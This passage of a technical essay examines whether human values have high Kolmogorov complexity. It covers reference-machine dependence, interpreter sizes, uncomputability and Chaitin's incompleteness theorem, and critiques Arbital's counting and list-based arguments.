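Aaronson replied that in practice the constants are rarely unreasonably large, and are much smaller than the number of particles in a mole, about $6 \times 10^{23}$. This is enough for the physics his post was about, since the entropy of a cup of coffee is a number of that order and a million bits more or less makes no difference to it. It is a poor answer for human values, because nobody in the debate has suggested that they take $10^{23}$ bits, and a million may be more than their total complexity.

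### A machine with one goal built in

Take an ordinary universal machine $L$ and build a new one, $L_V$, that behaves as follows:

$$L_V(0) = V, \qquad L_V(1p) = L(p).$$

If the input is the single bit 0, the machine outputs the person's utility function. If the input starts with 1, the machine discards that bit and runs the rest on $L$. It gives no output for anything else. $L_V$ is universal, because it can do whatever $L$ can do at the price of one extra bit. On this machine,

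$$K_{L_V}(V) = 1, \qquad K_{L_V}(x) = K_L(x) + 1 \ \text{ for every other } x.$$

On the altered machine, a person's values $V$ are the simplest object, and every other object has nearly the same complexity as before. Müller uses the same construction with a string of a million coin flips in place of $V$. If each bit of a program comes from a fair coin, an ordinary machine outputs that string with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, while Müller's altered machine outputs it with probability at least $1/2$.

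How does this fit with the invariance theorem? The theorem requires some $c$ such that $K_L(x) \le K_{L_V}(x) + c$ for every $x$. Put $V$ in the place of $x$:

$$K_L(V) \le 1 + c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \ge K_L(V) - 1.$$

The additive constant is at least as large as the complexity of $V$ on $L$, to within about a bit. It isn't much larger, because an interpreter for $L_V$ on $L$ needs only a compressed copy of $V$ and a short routine that checks the first bit. If $V$ takes a million bits on $L$, its complexities on the two machines differ by about a million bits, which is about the most the theorem allows.

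The invariance theorem alone is not enough to defend the claim that human values are complex. Anyone who argues that the choice of machine doesn't matter because the theorem's additive constant is small compared with $K(V)$ must first restrict the choice to machines for which the constant is small.

Someone could equally well rig the machine in favour of the complexity claim by making the number go up. Suppose that, given $0p$, a machine runs $p$ on $L$ and prints the result, unless the result is $V$, in which case it prints nothing. Given a thousand ones followed by $p$, it runs $p$ on $L$ and prints whatever results. This machine is universal, but its shortest program for $V$ is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest on $L$, while its shortest program for anything else is only one bit longer.

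Changing the reference machine can also reverse which of two goals is more complex. Suppose that on $L$ a goal of making diamonds, $D$, takes 5,000 bits and human values, $V$, take a million. On $L_V$, $D$ takes 5,001 bits and $V$ takes 1 bit. $L_V$ looks suspicious because it has a one-bit program for something so intricate, but a less conspicuous machine can also reverse the ranking. This machine runs every program as $L$ does, except that it prints $V$ when $L$ would print $D$, and $D$ when $L$ would print $V$. On it, $V$ takes 5,000 bits, $D$ takes a million, and every other string has the same complexity as on $L$.

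Drawing a goal at random by its program length requires choosing a language, and that choice affects the LessWrong wiki's and MIRI's claim that a randomly generated AI would be very unlikely to have human values. If a goal with complexity $K$ has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, then the diamond goal is $2^{995{,}000}$ times as probable as $V$ under $L$, and $V$ is more probable by the same factor under the machine that swaps them.

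Short programs are scarce on every machine, so a designer can give them to only a few strings on any one machine. If we fix the machine and then toss a coin a million times, the resulting string will almost certainly be complex on that machine, whatever its design. This counting argument shows that most strings are complex, but it doesn't rule out a short program for a string that the designer knew about, or for one that shares its structure with something the designer built in.

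The choice of reference machine can change the answer to a yes-or-no question about K as well as the value of K. One such question is whether an algorithm that can look up which strings are incompressible can quickly decide which programs ever finish running. Earlier work had shown that it can for some universal machines, but Milovanov builds one for which it can't. In this construction, a program that begins with a fixed number of zeros runs on an ordinary machine, and a program that begins with 1 gives access to a specially chosen set of short descriptions.

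### Interpreters between ordinary languages

A defender of the complexity claim can reply that the rigged machines are irrelevant because nobody would use $L_V$ to write software. According to this reply, any ordinary language gives a figure of many thousands of bits, and ordinary languages differ from one another by far less than that. Readers can check the second claim, because people have written the interpreters and published their sizes.

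*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives the smallest interpreters. Lambda calculus is a notation from mathematical logic in which everything is a function, and a program runs by substituting arguments into functions. Tromp writes it in bits: 00 starts the definition of a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of ones followed by a zero refers to a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 210 bits.

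Combinatory logic is simpler still, with two basic operations, S and K (unrelated to the K of Kolmogorov complexity). Tromp encodes them as 00 and 01, and uses a 1 to mark that one expression applies to another. An interpreter for combinatory logic written in binary lambda calculus takes 124 bits, and another six bits turn it into a complete machine. Switching from combinatory logic to lambda calculus therefore adds at most about 130 bits to any object's Kolmogorov complexity.

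Languages in everyday use give larger figures. The website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, hosts a 650-byte program that runs binary lambda calculus. Justine (2022) wrote one in 383 bytes of the machine code that ordinary desktop processors execute.

| What the program interprets | Language of the program | Size in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | Tromp |
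| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 210 | Tromp |
| Combinatory logic | Itself | 263 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Itself | 1,269 | Tromp, from an interpreter by Mazonka and Cristofani |
| Binary lambda calculus | Desktop machine code | 3,064 | Justine |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | IOCCC |
| Turing machines | Itself, in Roger Penrose's encoding | 5,495 | Tromp |

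The size of a language's interpreter for itself indicates how many bits the language needs to describe a system of about its own power. It isn't an additive constant between two different machines, since both machines are the same here and K doesn't differ between them. The sizes are upper bounds, because somebody may find a shorter interpreter.

All the figures in the table are for interpreters of small languages. Interpreters for larger languages take more bits. An implementation of Lisp in binary lambda calculus takes 163,654 bits, though it has many more features than it strictly needs. A complete Python with its libraries would take many times more.

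The direction matters when one tests the reply. Rearranging the invariance theorem gives

$$K_M(V) \ge K_L(V) - |i_M|,$$

where $i_M$ is the interpreter for the new language $M$ on the old language $L$. If $V$ takes a million bits in binary lambda calculus, it takes at least 836,346 in that version of Lisp, and at least 999,870 in combinatory logic. A claim of a million bits survives both changes.

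At smaller sizes, whether a lower bound carries over to another language depends on which language it was stated for. Arbital's illustrative figure for worthwhile happiness was 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. If this were a figure for binary lambda calculus, the Lisp interpreter would be about twenty times as long, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about Lisp. But Arbital's other example, the list of human values that supposedly won't fit into a page of code, is about Python. A page of Python is about 32,000 bits. If no Python program of that length is enough, then no binary lambda calculus program shorter than about 27,000 bits is enough either, assuming that an interpreter for binary lambda calculus is no longer in Python than in C. A lower bound for a rich language carries over to small languages with little loss, but the reverse may not be true. Python was therefore a good choice, though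 Arbital may not have chosen it for this reason.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. If $V$ is more complex than $D$ on one machine, it is also more complex on another as long as the gap is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. For combinatory logic and lambda calculus, a gap of several hundred bits is enough. A claim that one person's values take 9,000 bits and another's 8,500 would mean very little outside the language used to measure them.

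These bounds assume the worst case, in which every bit of the interpreter helps to describe $V$. A Lisp interpreter consists of rules for reading brackets, storing lists and looking up names, and it is difficult to see how these would help to describe friendship or boredom. One can make this precise. Suppose that $L$ receives the interpreter $i_M$ as an extra input. It can then run any program for $M$ with the help of a short fixed routine, which in Tromp's language is about as long as the self-interpreter, a few hundred bits. So $K_L(V|i_M) \le K_M(V) + c'$, where $c'$ is the length of the routine, and

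$$K_L(V) - K_M(V) \;\le\; \big[K_L(V) - K_L(V|i_M)\big] + c'.$$

The bracket is the number of bits that a full definition of $M$ saves in describing $V$. Changing to a richer language can therefore reduce the complexity of a person's values by at most the amount of information its definition contains about them, plus a few hundred bits. The definition of $L_V$ contains all of that information, while the definition of Lisp presumably contains almost none. If so, even a claim of 8,000 bits would still hold after a change to Lisp.

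This seems to me the best version of the reply, provided "seems" is read as a real hedge. No one can compute the bracket, and the judgement that it is small is based on what programming languages look like.

Ordinary languages are not perfectly neutral, either. In Python, the 11-character program `import this` prints "The Zen of Python", a list of nineteen aphorisms about good programming that runs to more than 800 characters. The text is in Python's standard library, so its complexity in Python is at most 88 bits. In a language without it, a programmer would have to write most of it out. The text is a small statement of what some people value, and Python has it built in, much as $L_V$ has $V$ built in. Standard libraries grow, so ordinary languages may contain more human culture in the future than they do now.

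A language could go much further and have human concepts built in. Let $h$ be a large body of such concepts, such as a dictionary, an encyclopedia or a trained model of human language, and let $L_h$ be the machine $L$ with $h$ always supplied as an extra input. If $h$ contains enough to interpret an English phrase about what thoughtful people want, a program for $V$ on $L_h$ could be as short as that phrase. By definition, $K_{L_h}(V) = K_L(V|h)$, so choosing this machine means conditioning on those concepts. Someone who calls human values simple because a sentence can express them may be right about $K(V|h)$, but Arbital's thesis is about $K(V)$.

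### The search for a natural machine

A principle that excludes $L_V$ would be better than a feeling that it is cheating. Müller tried to derive one from an asymmetry between the machines. $L_V$ can simulate $L$ with one extra bit, but $L$ needs an interpreter containing all of $V$ to simulate $L_V$. Perhaps unnatural machines are, in general, the ones that other machines need long interpreters to simulate.

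To turn this into a measure, Müller treats each bit of input as a step from one computer to another. Once $L_V$ has read a 1, it behaves like $L$, so the bit 1 leads from $L_V$ to $L$. Feeding in random bits, and leaving out any step to a computer that isn't universal, produces a random walk through all universal computers. From $L_V$ the walk goes straight to $L$. It returns only if the random bits spell out an interpreter containing $V$, which for a million-bit $V$ has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares could serve as weights, and averaging over all computers with these weights would give a complexity that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

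Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. The proof constructs an endless series of universal computers $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ that works rather like a computer virus. $M_i$ reads the next $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary computer, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of escape is 1/2 at the first computer, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never escaping is

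$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

So a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least a 28% chance of moving through new computers forever and never returning to $M_1$.

The method does work for some restricted sets of computers. For example, a set can admit only computers that reset to a fixed universal computer whenever a particular string of bits appears in the input. The walk then has stable shares, but someone has to choose the string and the fixed computer. Müller also shows that no such set can be the uniquely natural one. Any reversible rule that a program can carry out can be used to rewrite everything the computers in the set print. The new set has the same stable shares, now attached to the rewritten strings. The machine that swaps diamonds and human values is an ordinary machine with such a rule applied to its output.

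Müller interprets rewriting as renaming. A physicist who wants the complexity of the state of a box of gas has to record the state as a string, and may list positions before velocities or velocities before positions. Neither format is privileged, and a utility function has no privileged format either. Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the additive constants must fail. This conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which cover only the random walk, but the difficulty is real. Most formats people would actually use are easy to convert into one another, so changing between them adds few bits. A format that swaps the string for diamonds with the string for human values requires a long converter. We would like to reject the format for that reason, but the length of the converter depends on the language in which we write it.

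The size of a self-interpreter can't settle which reference machine to use, because a machine designed to give $V$ a short program can also have a short self-interpreter. Tromp describes his definition of complexity as arguably as simple as possible, and his self-interpreter takes 210 bits, compared with 5,495 for Penrose's. But suppose a machine outputs $V$ when given "0", runs $p$ on itself when given "10" followed by $p$, and runs $p$ on $L$ when given "11" followed by $p$. Its self-interpreter takes only two bits, and its program for $V$ takes one.

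Another proposal is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. They call Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. Their results also show that requiring short interpreters is not always enough when an agent acts on the complexities instead of just reporting them.

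Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then construct a universal machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment. The agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If it is actually in the normal environment, it never finds out, because the two environments look identical while it follows the policy.

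With $\varepsilon$ at one thousandth, the threatening environment keeps a weight of about 99.9%, however long the agent obeys. The new machine can imitate the original one with only 10 extra bits. For the original machine to imitate the new one, the interpreter has to describe the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and these descriptions can all be short if the policy is to do nothing. A constant that would make no difference to a claim about a million-bit utility function can therefore determine everything an agent does.

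For this reason, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. The problem arises when agents don't try enough different actions to correct their initial assumptions, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method reduces it. Leike and Hutter add that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats about what happens later can't influence it.

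Most authors simply choose a machine. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive features of physics from algorithmic probability, cites the invariance inequalities as its reason for fixing an arbitrary universal machine. An arbitrary choice is reasonable when the results hold for every universal machine, or when enough data accumulate that the choice stops mattering. Philosophers who think all reasoning starts from prior opinions may not regard the choice as a defect, since for them picking a machine is one way of stating a prior.

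Neither defence transfers easily to the complexity of value. No stream of data gradually corrects a wrong figure for $K(V)$, and if the choice of machine reflects a prior opinion, then "human values are complex" partly reports what the speaker already found simple. Anyone who wants to claim more has to specify which machines count. Armstrong and Mindermann do this with a condition called "c-reasonable", which limits how many bits certain basic operations may take. A plainer version of the claim would be that no program below a stated length specifies human values in any general-purpose language designed without them in mind. This claim is definite, though vaguer than "high Kolmogorov complexity" suggests, and it leaves open how anyone could show that no such program exists.

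## What uncomputability rules out

No algorithm can determine, for every string and every length limit, whether a program shorter than the limit outputs the string. Running all the short programs to check that none of them outputs $V$, the string that specifies human values, doesn't work because some programs never finish. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be stuck in a loop or may print $V$ tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can distinguish these cases for every program.

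### The Berry argument

Suppose some program computes the complexity K of any string. We can use it to build a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above $n$. Such a string always exists, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer.

The second program contains the first program, a short search routine and the number $n$. Let $q$ be the length of everything except $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. The string $x_n$ that comes out then satisfies

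$$n < K(x_n) \le q + \log_2 n,$$

give or take a few bits. For large $n$ this is impossible. If $q$ is 100,000 and $n$ is a million, a program of about 100,020 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So no program computes K.

The argument turns a paradox named after the librarian G. G. Berry into a proof. The phrase "the first whole number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" names that number in far fewer. In English this is a puzzle about what "name" means, but for programs "outputs" has an exact meaning, so the contradiction refutes the assumption that led to it.

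Computing a lower bound or a list of candidates instead of the exact value doesn't help much. A program that returns guaranteed lower bounds on K, and may return 0 when it finds nothing better, can't return arbitrarily high bounds. If it could, the same search would find the first string with a guaranteed bound above $n$, and the same contradiction would follow. *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (Teutsch and Zimand, 2014) lists this among several known obstacles. Another is that if an algorithm returns a list of candidate values that must include the true K, then at almost every length $n$ there is some string for which the list has to include a fixed fraction of the numbers up to about $n$.

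These results are about methods that work for every string, and $V$ is one string. If $K(V)$ is 812,004, then `print(812004)` correctly computes it. The difficulty is knowing that 812,004 is the right number, so for a single string the relevant limit is on what people can prove.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough for a program to check whether a text is a valid proof. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Nearly all ordinary mathematics can be carried out in one such system, the set theory ZFC.

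Let the proof-checker of a sound system take $N$ bits. Write a program that generates every possible text in order of length and passes each one to the checker. It stops at the first valid proof that some particular string $x$ has complexity above $m$, and prints $x$. The program contains the checker, the number $m$ and a fixed routine of $c$ bits, so its length is about

$$N + \log_2 m + c.$$

If $m$ is larger than this, the program can never find the proof it searches for, because it would then print a string of complexity above $m$ although the program itself is shorter than $m$. The system therefore contains no proof that any particular string has complexity above $m$. Gregory Chaitin removed the logarithm by having the program calculate $m$ from the length of its own input, which leaves a limit of $N$ plus a constant. His *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974) concludes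 that proving a particular $n$-bit string is random takes about $n$ bits of axioms.

(For theories that include basic arithmetic, consistency is enough, as *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the theorem. If a program of $m$ bits or fewer does print $x$, the theory can prove this by going through the computation, and would contradict itself if it also proved $K(x) > m$.)

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough estimate that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. A string of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a lower figure of 5,000 bits for ZFC. Most 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC cannot prove this for any of them.

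The two estimates presumably assume different machines or encodings. A claim that human values take a million bits uses a figure higher than both. The claim that they don't fit into a page of Python, about 32,000 bits, falls between them, so the theorem might or might not rule out a proof of it. In practice, proofs become infeasible at much lower bounds. Proving a lower bound of 40 bits by going through the programs one at a time would require showing that each of about 1.1 trillion shorter programs either prints something else or never finishes.

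The theorem does not make complex strings rare or cast doubt on their existence. nLab, a mathematicians' wiki, points out that the limit applies to provable complexity, and that a system may well prove that strings above it exist without being able to prove that any particular string is one of them. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* adds that a program can work out a suitable limit from a description of the theory, but no single algorithm can return, for every such theory, a string whose complexity is above that limit. Tossing a coin enough times almost always produces such a string.

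If we add "$K(V)$ is above one million" to the axioms, the new system proves the claim in one line. The theorem still holds, because the new axiom has $V$ written out in it, which makes the checker at least as long as the shortest description of $V$. Chaitin writes that in some circumstances "one only gets out of a set of axioms what one puts in".

The theorem also applies only to strings that the proof identifies. Anyone can prove that the first string with complexity above a million has complexity above a million, but nobody can prove which string that is. This matters for human values because nobody has written out $V$, and people refer to it only by descriptions such as "what this person cares about". An argument from facts about how people came to have their values could in principle support a high figure for $K(V)$ under that description. Its conclusion would be as certain as its premises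 about the world.

### What the limit depends on

Chaitin interpreted the limit as a measure of a theory's power, so that a theory with more information in its axioms could prove higher complexities. Raatikainen (1998) argues in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that this is wrong and that the limit mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of how to number programs.

Raatikainen measures the complexity of $x$ by the smallest code number of a machine that prints it, and shows how to make the limit zero for any theory. Take the machine that searches the theory's proofs for a statement that some string has complexity above 0, and renumber the machines so that this one has the number 0. If it ever found such a proof, it would print a string, and that string would have complexity 0. So the theory cannot prove that anything has complexity above zero, even if it is full set theory.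 (The machine has to search for statements about the very numbering in which it is number 0. A standard theorem about self-referring programs guarantees that such a machine exists.)

A rigged machine can also raise the limit on provable lower bounds. One of the machines in the previous section prints $V$ only if the program starts with a thousand ones. It follows directly from this definition that $V$ has a complexity of at least 1,000 on that machine, and with a million ones the bound would be a million. This doesn't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because the constant $c$ includes the extra bits needed to run an arbitrary program on the machine, and their number is now at least as large as the bound. The claim that nobody can prove a large lower bound therefore assumes a machine chosen without $V$ in mind.

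Raatikainen's criticism therefore does little to help anyone who hopes to prove the complexity claim. It undermines a philosophical interpretation of the number, but on any ordinary machine there is still a number above which a given formal system cannot prove lower bounds on complexity.

### Upper bounds that keep falling

Upper bounds on $K(x)$ are much easier to get. We can run all programs in parallel so that we don't get stuck on one that never finishes. In the first round, we run the first program for one step. In the second, we run the first two programs for two steps each, and so on. Whenever a program finishes and has printed $x$, we record its length if it is the shortest so far. Every program gets as much time as it needs, so the shortest program for $x$ eventually finishes, and from then on the recorded length equals $K(x)$.

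There is no general way to tell when the record is final. It starts at most a few bits above the length of $x$, and each improvement lowers it by at least one bit, so it can improve only finitely many times. But the wait for the next improvement has no computable limit. If a program could calculate, for any $x$, how long the search must run before the record is final, it could run the search for that long and read off $K(x)$, which the Berry argument rules out.

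Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, places this in E. M. Gold's theory of trial and error. A machine solves a problem in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Schubert proves that a machine can find, in the limit, the shortest programs for any finite table of inputs and outputs. Gold commented that somebody who always acts on the latest guess will eventually be acting on correct information, but if an AI has a wrong goal, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

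The digits of pi show how far an upper bound can be from the truth. Stored as text at eight bits a character, the first million decimal digits take up 8 million bits. A general-purpose compressor such as gzip shortens a file by exploiting repeated passages and differences in how often characters occur. The digits of pi offer no more of either than random digits would, so the compressor can only save space by using fewer than eight bits per digit. Ten equally common digits need $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits each, and the compressed file ends up somewhat above 3.32 million bits. Judging by this result, the digits appear to have almost no pattern.

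The following Python program prints the same digits.

```
import sys;sys.set_int_max_str_digits(0)
x=p=3*10**1000009
k=1
while x:x=x*k//(4*k+4);k+=2;p+=x//k
print(p//10**10)
```

The program adds up a series for pi in whole-number arithmetic, with ten spare digits to absorb rounding errors. Its first line switches off a Python safety limit on printing long numbers. The program has 115 characters, or 920 bits, so the compressor's figure was too high by a factor of more than 3,600. People found the program because they knew about circles, and no search for repeated passages would have led to it.

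A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants dropped when mathematicians learned how to calculate them. Aaronson replied that it did not, any more than a number becomes composite when someone first writes it down. Only the best known upper bound fell. Similarly, if someone published a short specification of human values, the complexity of those values would not change, but many people would turn out to have been wrong about it.

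### Goals that cover infinitely many outcomes

So far $V$ has been a finite list of utilities. Anyone can confirm that a short program produces a finite string by running it and comparing the output. If a utility function covers infinitely many outcomes, nobody can finish the comparison.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Given any program $P$, we can write two programs that each take a whole number $n$. The first returns 0 for every $n$. The second runs $P$ for $n$ steps, then returns 1 if $P$ has finished and 0 if it hasn't. Both always give an answer, and they compute the same function exactly when $P$ never finishes. An algorithm that could compare any two programs would therefore also decide which programs finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

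Suppose a long program computes a woman's utility for every possible outcome, and someone offers a much shorter program as a replacement. Testing outcomes one by one will eventually reveal any disagreement between the two, but it can never confirm that they agree on every outcome. A proof sometimes can. Programmers do prove that two sorting routines always give the same result, and a short specification of values might come with a similar proof. But no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always agree.

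Finding the *shortest* program is harder still. *A guided tour of minimal indices and shortest descriptions* (Schaefer, 1998) surveys the known results. If all programs are numbered, a program is minimal when no program with a smaller number computes the same function. Mathematicians have known since 1972 that deciding which programs are minimal has exactly the difficulty that logicians write as $\emptyset''$, two levels above what an ordinary program can decide.

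If we had a device that decides which programs finish, we could compute K for any finite string by discarding the programs that don't finish and running the rest in order of length. Conversely, Milovanov cites an earlier proof that a list of the incompressible strings is enough to decide which programs finish. For functions, the device would not be enough to recognise minimal programs. Teutsch (2007) explains in *Noncomputable Spectral Sets* that anyone who could recognise them could also decide which programs finish when the programs themselves have access to such a device.

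Even much weaker versions of the task are impossible. Schaefer shows that no algorithm can take any two programs, label each as minimal or not minimal, and always get at least one label right. Teutsch and Zimand extend this to any fixed number of programs, for numberings in which a change of programming language adds only a constant number of bits. Nor can any algorithm produce an endless list of minimal programs, for a reason similar to the Berry argument. A short program could run the listing algorithm until it produced a program much longer than itself, and then imitate that program. The listed program would then have a shorter equivalent, so it could not be minimal.

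Teutsch and Zimand also report that, for strings, an algorithm can take $n$ bits and return a list of roughly $n^2$ candidates that always includes a description whose length is within a constant of the shortest. For a million bits, that is on the order of a trillion candidates instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, although the algorithm does not identify the right one. It is not known whether anything similar is possible for functions. Teutsch and Zimand show that a list certain to contain the minimal program itself must grow at least with the square of the given program's length, and in some numberings must be exponentially long.

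Schubert's result for functions is weaker than the one for finite tables in a similar way. A machine that receives a function's values one at a time cannot in general settle on a shortest program, but an infinite collection of machines can come close. The first machine looks for the shortest program that fits the first value, the second for the shortest that fits the first two, and so on. Each machine eventually settles on a program, and for all but finitely many machines that program is correct for every input. No general method can identify which machines those are. If the programming language allows only programs that always finish, one machine is enough, which is an early hint that limits on running time make these questions easier.

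### What this means for the complexity claim

The claim that $K(V)$ is above a million means that no program up to that length outputs $V$. If the claim is false, running a program within that length that outputs $V$ would refute it. If it is true, and $K$ is defined relative to an ordinary machine, mathematicians' usual axioms cannot prove it. The absence of a proof is therefore not evidence against the claim, since there would be no proof whether it was true or false.

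The refutation is harder than this makes it sound, because checking a proposed program's output against $V$ requires $V$, which nobody has. A critic could show that a page of code ranks a few thousand outcomes as thoughtful people do. A proponent could answer that the code differs from $V$ on outcomes nobody has considered, and neither could settle the disagreement by running the program. Arbital's fragility examples involve this kind of outcome, where everything looks right until one notices that nobody is conscious.

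Uncomputability does not by itself make the claim meaningless. When some of Aaronson's readers called Kolmogorov complexity in general meaningless, he replied that K is well defined even though it can't be computed. Similarly, nobody can establish by measurement that a physical curve is continuous, since that would take infinite precision, but physicists use calculus anyway. Chaitin went further and suggested that mathematicians should be willing to adopt unproved statements based on evidence, as number theorists already do with the Riemann hypothesis.

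This reply seems right, but it depends on knowing how the string arose. After a million coin tosses, we can be almost certain that the result has a complexity above 999,900, with a chance of error below $2^{-99}$, even though this can never be proved. A million random-looking bits found on an unlabelled disk, however, might be the binary digits of pi. An account of where human values came from would therefore be better evidence of their complexity than examining the values themselves, however closely.

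Most of the evidence people cite is that philosophers have looked for a simple principle behind human values for more than two thousand years and have not agreed on one. How much this failure shows depends on how likely the search was to succeed if such a principle exists. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% probability to the existence of a short specification. If the search had a 90% chance of finding it, failure should reduce that probability to about 9%. If the search had a 1% chance, failure should reduce it only to about 49.7%. Similarly, gzip has almost no chance of finding the short program that generates the digits of pi, so its failure to compress them is very weak evidence that no such program exists.

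Philosophers were probably good at searching for principles that a person can understand and that fit into a sentence or two. Their failure to find one is decent evidence that none exists, but it's not conclusive, because they also disagree about which verdicts a correct principle should give. Some utilitarians think that the search succeeded long ago and that everyone else has rejected the answer. Philosophers also didn't search the space of programs. A sentence about happiness relies on a stock of human concepts, $h$, so the failure to find a short principle is mainly evidence about $K(V|h)$. A 20,000-bit program that generated human values in a way nobody has thought of might look no more like an ethical theory than the five lines above look like a circle.

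Uncomputability is less of a problem for Arbital's version of the thesis than for the wiki's, because Arbital's concerns only what is "reliably knowable", and a long search by capable people is direct evidence about that. A programmer who has to give an AI a goal this decade cannot use a short program that nobody can find, even if $K(V)$ is low.

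## Arguments that human values have no short description

Nobody can prove from ordinary axioms that $K(V)$ is large, so arguments for the complexity claim are based on what human values are like and how people came to have them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from the details of human behaviour. Arbital gives other arguments, one of which uses almost no facts about humans.

### Counting compressible strings

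The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An exact specification of worthwhile happiness is a string of, say, 1,000 bytes.
2. Almost no 1,000-byte string has a much shorter description.
3. So the specification almost certainly has no much shorter description.

The second premise follows from the scarcity of short programs, and the true figure is far more extreme than Arbital's. The article says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of these strings can be compressed to 990 bytes. A thousand bytes are 8,000 bits and 990 bytes are 7,920, so there are fewer than $2^{7921}$ short enough programs for $2^{8000}$ strings. The compressible share is therefore below

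$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79},$$

or about one in $6 \times 10^{23}$. Arbital's figure is $2^{-10}$, roughly what a saving of ten *bits* would give, so the article may have confused bits with bytes. For compression to ten bytes, the share is below $2^{-7919}$.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a third premise, that the specification resembles a string drawn at random, with every 1,000-byte string equally likely. This is false of anything a person would write. In the standard ASCII encoding, every byte of plain English text starts with a zero. Leaving out these zeros shortens a 1,000-character definition to 7,000 bits. If the routine that puts them back takes no more than 920 bits, every such definition belongs to the tiny compressible minority, regardless of what it says about happiness. If the 1,000 bytes are instead the *shortest* specification, the conclusion is true by definition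 and doesn't need the counting argument.

A weaker premise can repair the argument. Suppose that the process that produced human values could have had many different results, and that no single result had a probability above $2^{-m}$. Fewer than $2^{m-s+1}$ results have a complexity of $m-s$ bits or less, so the chance of getting one of them is below

$$2^{m-s+1} \times 2^{-m} = 2^{1-s}.$$

If $m$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 21, the chance that $K(V)$ is 9,979 or less is under one in a million. This version of the argument is valid, but it depends on a historical fact about how many ways human values could have turned out.

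The counting argument also applies only to $V$, the full specification, and not to $A$, the set of goals that would achieve enough value. Suppose one goal in $2^{200}$ is good enough, and the good ones are scattered among all programs without any pattern. Someone checking programs in order of length could expect to find a good one at around 200 bits, even if $V$ takes a million bits to specify. Whether a simple instruction could happen to produce good outcomes depends on how rare acceptable goals are, and counting strings can't establish that. Arbital concedes that there is no central demonstration that all simple proposals must fail.

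### Does a long list need many bits?

Arbital's basic intuition comes from Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list has eighteen entries, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive lists proposed.

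The argument is that these goods do not reduce to one another, so no single principle covers them. People often object that we want things like freedom only because they make us happy. Arbital answers by considering other ways to produce happiness. An AI designed only to maximize happiness, and able to change the world only slightly, might give people more freedom because that would make them slightly happier. A powerful AI would find a more effective way to produce happiness, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to provide freedom. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves something out values freedom for its own sake.

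This is a good test of whether one value is only a means to another, but it doesn't measure how long a description the values need. No prime number is a multiple of another prime, yet a one-line program prints them all. Similarly, values could come from a short rule even if none of them is a means to another.

Frankena himself shortened a different list, that of the moral virtues. In *Ethics*, he calls a set of virtues cardinal if none of them can be derived from another and all other moral virtues can be derived from them. He thought there were two, benevolence and justice, and that love, courage, temperance, honesty, gratitude and considerateness all followed from these. Faith, hope and wisdom did not, so he classed them as religious or intellectual virtues instead of moral ones. The reduction still relies partly on the longer list, because benevolence is a disposition to do good, and a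 program for it has to include a description of what is good for people.

The number of entries matters less than it seems. Frankena's list is about 600 characters long, or fewer than 5,000 bits, and takes up less than a sixth of a page of code. Arbital's claim that the list doesn't fit into a page of Python must therefore be about the definitions of the entries, on a machine that has no concept of a friend or a joke. That claim may well be true, but it would be nearly as true of a list with "friendship" as its only entry. Eighteen definitions would also share a lot of material, since most need a definition of a person.

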